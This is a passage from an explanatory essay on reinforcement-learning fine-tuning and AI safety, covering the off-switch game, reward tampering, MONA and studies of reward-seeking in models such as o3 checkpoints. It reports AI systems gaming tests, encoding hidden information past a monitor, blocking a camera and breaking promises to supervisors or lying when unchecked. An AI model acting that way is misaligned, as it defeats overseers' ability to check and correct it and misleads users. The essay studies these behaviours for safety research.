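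The analogy is imperfect because the model's own tokens determine when it reaches the limit. Ignoring the limit may also be the wrong aim, because if users face the same limit, 0.45 is the correct value for the model to learn.

### The off-switch game

An agent might accept shutdown because it is uncertain what a person wants, which is a better reason than never having learned about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, which gives the person a utility of U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person, who knows U, to allow it or switch the robot off.

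If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Waiting is then never worth less than acting at once or switching off, for the same reason that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. Suppose U is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on how reliable the person is.

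| How often the person decides wrongly | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.80 | Wait |
| 20% of the time | 1.28 | Wait |
| 40% of the time | 0.76 | Act at once |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | Act at once |

The break-even error rate is about 31%. If the robot is certain that the utility is 3, any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting at once better than waiting. Whether the robot should defer therefore depends on both its uncertainty and the person's competence. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

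Nothing in a single response corresponds to the person's move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent in an ordinary MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward if it can't learn more about the reward along the way, because replacing the possible reward functions with their average leaves its optimal behaviour unchanged. This applies to single responses in both the token-level MDP and the bandit. The Bayesian model doesn't add uncertainty about the reward, because its prior is over responses and it treats the reward as given.

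A conversation can include the missing move. Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks where U varies as above, the user can approve or veto each proposal, and the reward is the true value to the user. If users are reliable, asking first earns 1.8 and acting at once earns 1, so training favours asking. This works even if the network has no explicit belief about the user's utility.

But if the agent gets a reward of 3 for finishing the task, regardless of what the user wanted, every veto lowers its reward. The agent is then in the same position as the robot that is certain of U. Coding agents that are rewarded for passing a test suite are probably closer to this case. A multi-turn setting therefore isn't enough for the theorem's encouraging conclusion to hold, because the conclusion also depends on what the developer rewards.

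Later work has changed the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws the action's utility before the robot chooses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command, which the robot can block or trigger. The aim is a robot that obeys the command, neither blocks nor triggers it, and otherwise does its job. The paper treats the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, whereas a score based only on the task gives obedience no value of its own.

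### Reward tampering needs a path to the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward process from gaming it. The process includes the program that computes the reward, the information the program reads and any means of updating the program. An agent games the process if it gives a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and tampers with it if it rewrites the program or interferes with the program's inputs or updates.

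Reward tampering can be analysed with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because a variable on such a path may turn out to make no difference to the reward.

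In the causal diagram for a single response, the prompt affects the response, and both the response and the reward model's parameters affect the score. The response doesn't affect those parameters, so training gives the language model no incentive to change them, though it may give a strong incentive to fool the reward model. The same holds if we treat each token as an action, since tokens affect the score only through the finished text.

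When developers retrain the reward model on ratings of the policy's own responses, a response can indirectly affect the scores of later responses by changing the ratings and, through them, the reward model's parameters. However, the usual update credits each response only with its own score, so the objective doesn't include its effect on later scores. Everitt and colleagues model agents that keep learning in the environment that computes their rewards. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training that collects data and learns in separate phases, but they don't work out the details.

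For a coding agent, the diagram may contain a path from a command through a test file to the score. Another path may run through a log that a judge reads, which would let the agent tamper with the judge's input. A developer can remove the first path by running the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit.

Where such a path exists, the policy can learn to tamper without a plan. If it samples a command that changes the tests and gets a higher reward, REINFORCE makes that command more likely.

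### Shortening the horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves the paths in place but changes the objective. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward. It cites Denison and colleagues (2024) for a case of reward hacking by language model agents.

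Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

rₜ + approvalₜ

In MONA, a step is a whole turn rather than a token, so each turn is optimised as if it were a separate contextual bandit round with the history as the context. An agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

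Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 for being valid, and the code passes 60% of thorough tests and 100% of trivial ones. With γ = 1, trivial tests score higher under ordinary training, by 2.0 to 1.6. If the overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial ones 0, thorough tests score higher under MONA, by 1.5 to 1.0. The overseer needs to recognise a good test suite but doesn't need to detect the later exploit.

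Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model reached a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model had learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. They ran each method ten times.

In the second MONA experiment, the model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Nationality helped predict how the loan would perform. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in a form the monitor missed, but training with MONA did not. In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned reward when a camera saw it move a block to a target. The ordinary agent obstructed the camera's view so that it could score twice, while the MONA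 agent scored once.

The researchers designed these small tests to contain a multi-step exploit, and the two with language models have only two steps each. The tests show that the method can work as intended, but not how often such exploits arise in normal training.

The MONA paper also proves that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The power-seeking theorem gives a similar result at γ = 0. Only the next state's reward then matters in the two-room example, so having more places to stay no longer makes going right more likely to be optimal.

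This protection depends on approval not being based on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on what happened later, multi-step reward hacking could return. An agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example through flattery. And even if training gives a model no incentive to carry out a multi-step exploit, it might do so for other reasons, such as a character it has picked up elsewhere.

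MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players at the time, so a human overseer would probably have withheld approval. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought the risks from incomprehensible strategies were limited. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

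## Does training on reward produce a model that pursues reward?

Many safety arguments assume that training on reward produces a model that tries to get reward. None of the four formal models of fine-tuning implies this, because they describe only the probabilities of responses. In the four-response example, two networks might always write BB, one because training has made B likely at both positions and the other because it works out which string the scorer will rate highest. These networks are the same policy in all four formal models, but they might behave differently if told that AB now scores highest.

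### What reward does to a network

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who was lead author on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, challenged the assumption that training on reward produces a model that pursues reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the essay for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any internal concept of reward. In the REINFORCE update, the reward affects how far the parameters move, but the network doesn't receive it as an input. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, gives the extreme case of a model that has simply memorised good actions for every training environment.

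Training could still favour reward-seeking. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training reinforces an internal pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it reinforced, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. The essay uses "motivation" loosely enough to include a tendency to close every open bracket, and doesn't assume that the network has separate machinery for motives.

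Reasoning about what the scorer will reward can earn high reward on any task where the model can infer how scoring works. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. This is compatible with Turner's argument that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the algorithm, since it can still become more common if the model sometimes seeks reward and earns high reward by doing so.

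### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model or verifier in training, or a monitor after release. The definition covers a model that seeks approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

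A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which beliefs it acts on, because it can act on a belief without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that present a false claim as fact. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model can't just copy a response from them.

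Teaching a single belief gave ambiguous results. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and it began to use comprehensions. To avoid this, the full method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measurement is

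gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of outputs that have feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

The experiment used three choices of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once. The parties with preferences about these choices were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because there is little reason to expect a coding model to follow it. Teaching the model each party's preference took about 4,600 documents.

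The researchers first tested the method on models with known dispositions, because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model pursues. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved it towards users, so the method is probably better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at finding the point where it favours no one.

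Redwood Research supplied two further models that it had trained to hack their rewards. Højmark and colleagues averaged the gap on comprehensions over the grader's three opponents. For gpt-oss-120b, the average rose from 33 points before the training in reward hacking to 86 points after it, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that this fits Redwood's own assessment of how strongly each model had learned to hack.

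### What happened during the o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of party pair, style choice and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This helps to rule out the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of realistic programming exercises.

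The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The new documents described an agent that could finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed for its coding task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

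| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and most of the gap came from documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint may already have been acting as if its grader rewarded only finished tasks, a reasonable assumption given its training on test suites.

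These results are hard to reconcile with a table of memorised actions, because the same prompt led to different behaviour when only the model's belief differed. They also give a reason to distrust some safety tests. A model that keeps promises because it expects a grader to check for honesty will pass an honesty test, but may stop keeping promises when it expects no check.

But the measurement doesn't show the optimisation over many steps that the original power-seeking theorem assumes. A model can write single quotes to satisfy a grader without planning beyond the current response. The checkpoints also predate safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

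The effect may not be general, either. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for reward-seeking to develop, or the result may depend on which tasks its developers chose, but one attempt on one model can't distinguish between these possibilities.

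Other evidence comes from models' internal representations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward.

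### When training should favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking wins. In one environment, let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, u its average reward when it does, and v its average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is

J = p u + (1 − p) v

The essay calls v the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to another. If z is the log-odds of p, following the gradient gives

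dz/dt = p(1 − p)(u − v)

Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than the local habits do. Both skills also improve with practice, reward-seeking skill u in proportion to p and local skill v in proportion to 1 − p. If reward-seeking starts out rare, the local skill gets almost all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. If it does, the pressure toward reward-seeking disappears, and the model ends up with good habits but does not pursue reward.

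Training in N environments at once changes the balance. Suppose the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between environments, while each local skill has to be learned separately. All N environments then push on the same z. While p is small, the equation implies

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) − N · G(t)

where G(t) is the advantage u − v added up over the training time t. Reward-seeking takes off if N · G reaches 1/p(0) before the local skills catch up. If G can reach 10 by then, the number of environments needed is as follows.

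| Initial probability of reasoning about reward | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |

A starting probability ten times lower thus requires about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* calls the required number the critical diversity and finds that it forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales. The conclusion holds even without more compute, because dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments gives the model as much practice at reward-seeking as before but less at each local skill.

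The essay also simulates environments that differ in difficulty and in their similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still increases with diversity, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The argument depends on these two conditions, but the essay measures neither. It recommends testing them on small models in which researchers can set the advantage and the starting probability.

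The separation between the two skills is the least realistic assumption, because a model that seeks reward by passing tests still has to know how to program. The essay suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could draw on local skill. A commenter argued the reverse, that reasoning about the grader would then be an extra step with little benefit, so training would do better to improve the local skill directly. The answer probably depends on the task. Reasoning about the grader helps little with a proof that a program checks line by line, but it may help a lot when the instructions are vague and the scoring rule is easy to guess. Another comment pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments, so diverse environments favour any widely useful skill, not reward-seeking in particular.

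In this model, no training, however diverse, can produce reward-seeking if its starting probability is exactly zero. Soubki and colleagues show the same limit in a small GRPO simulation, where a trait correlated with high reward can't spread if no response displays it. But language models are trained on a lot of text about reward and graders, so a starting probability of zero is unlikely.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, moves from a toy model to a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation accounts for the total change in a trait during training, while the framework is meant to measure the separate pressures that make the trait more or less common. The framework also predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such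 as seeking reward. The researchers tested the decomposition in several training pipelines. Such measurements could explain the o3 result, since a growing gap shows that reward-seeking increased but not which feature of the training increased it.

### Motives that earn the same reward

If two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, they receive the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines what policy gradients do in that case. Its model first samples a motive m with probability w(m), and the motive then determines the response. Each motive has its own adjustable score, as ordinary responses do.

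Suppose a model fails 90% of the time, succeeds 6% of the time because it is trying to help the user, and succeeds 4% of the time because it is trying to please the grader. With a reward of 1 for success, the exact gradient gives

d/dt log(w(help) / w(please)) = (w(help) − w(please)) (1 − J)

where J is the success rate. The right-hand side is positive, so the more common motive keeps pulling ahead, although both earn the same reward. This happens because training reinforces a motive only when the model acts on it.

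| Success rate | Successes due to trying to help | Successes due to trying to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |

With the starting values of 6% and 4% swapped, 92% of the successes would end up coming from the attempt to please the grader. The success rate would be the same at every step, so a developer watching the reward curve couldn't tell the two runs apart.

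If we count the motive as part of the outcome, the split in the Bayesian model stays at 60 to 40 however far training goes, because the tilted distribution preserves the ratio between outcomes with equal rewards. The learning dynamics, by contrast, turn a modest lead into a large one. With noisy updates from small samples, Geodesic's simulated runs drifted toward one motive or the other even from an equal start.

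The result relies on each motive having its own score, and Geodesic doesn't claim that real language models behave this way. It cites Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who saw similar dynamics under reinforcement learning, but their models were also artificial, having first been fine-tuned to have a known mixture of behaviours.

Geodesic also considers motives with unequal rewards. In this model, an honest attempt solves 80% of the tasks, while a hack always gets full reward. If both start equally common, the policy learns to hack. If hacking starts rare enough, the policy learns the honest approach first, but with enough further training it moves to the hack as long as the hack still earns more reward. Sampling noise makes hacking more likely, because a few early hacks can push a run towards it from a starting point that would have been safe with exact gradients.

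The starting point also matters because the reward function evaluates only the motives the model explores, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out. This is the coverage problem applied to the reasons behind a response instead of the response itself.

### How behaviour spreads to other prompts

Training also changes how models behave on tasks it never rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and research sabotage among the behaviours that reward hacking might lead to.

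In a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scorer is acceptable, so a hack no longer conflicts with the instructions. The model may produce the same hacks and earn the same rewards, but bad behaviour spreads less to other tasks. The spread must therefore depend on more than which actions earned reward.

Good behaviour can spread as well. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. They ran more than 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and the resulting model did better on most of them than a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute. This is encouraging, but the higher scores could reflect either better values or a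 better sense of what graders of such tests look for. A contrastive test like the one on o3 would help to distinguish these explanations.

A contextual bandit with separate prompts cannot predict any of this. Suppose training makes one small update after response y to prompt x, with advantage A and learning rate η. The log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by about

η A ∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x)

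If every prompt has its own parameters, the product of the gradients for two different prompts is zero, so training on one prompt cannot change behaviour on another. A posterior computed separately for each prompt has the same limitation. In a real network the prompts share weights, so the product can be positive or negative. This explains why behaviour spreads between prompts, but there are far too many pairs of prompts and responses to compute every product.

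Learned motives would make the problem smaller. Geodesic's model gives the policy as a mixture,

π(y | x) = Σ w(m) π_m(y | x)

where π_m is how the model responds when it acts on motive m. Training on coding tasks changes the weights w(m), and this changes behaviour wherever the motives lead to different responses. Suppose the motive of pleasing the grader leads to lies when nobody is checking, and the motive of helping never does. At a 99% success rate in training, the model in the table would lie on about 8% of unchecked tasks. The model that started with the two motives swapped would lie on about 91% of them.

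Bayesian inference can represent such a spread if its prior covers motives, or whole policies, instead of the responses to one prompt. But using a single set of weights for all prompts is too simple. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a version in which motives and skills transfer more between similar domains, and the simulations in *Physics of RL* work the same way. A model might then reason about graders in coding tasks, where it practiced doing so during training, but hardly ever in casual conversation.

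So far, researchers can only weakly predict how training a model on one trait will affect its other traits. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project that used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train models towards or away from each of 24 traits, then measured the effect on all the others. The best of 16 sets of predictions had a rank correlation with the results of about 0.3, or 0.36 under a more lenient way of scoring blank entries. The highest achievable score was about 0.85. A set of predictions based on human psychology was among the best.

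Shared weights also offer a way to limit the spread of reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues used a monitor to flag reward hacks during training, and confined the updates from flagged responses to a separate set of parameters, which they removed afterwards. This could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed. The experiments used small models and simple monitors. Still, the missed hacks must have depended partly on what the network learned from the flagged ones, which wouldn't happen if each prompt were a separate bandit.
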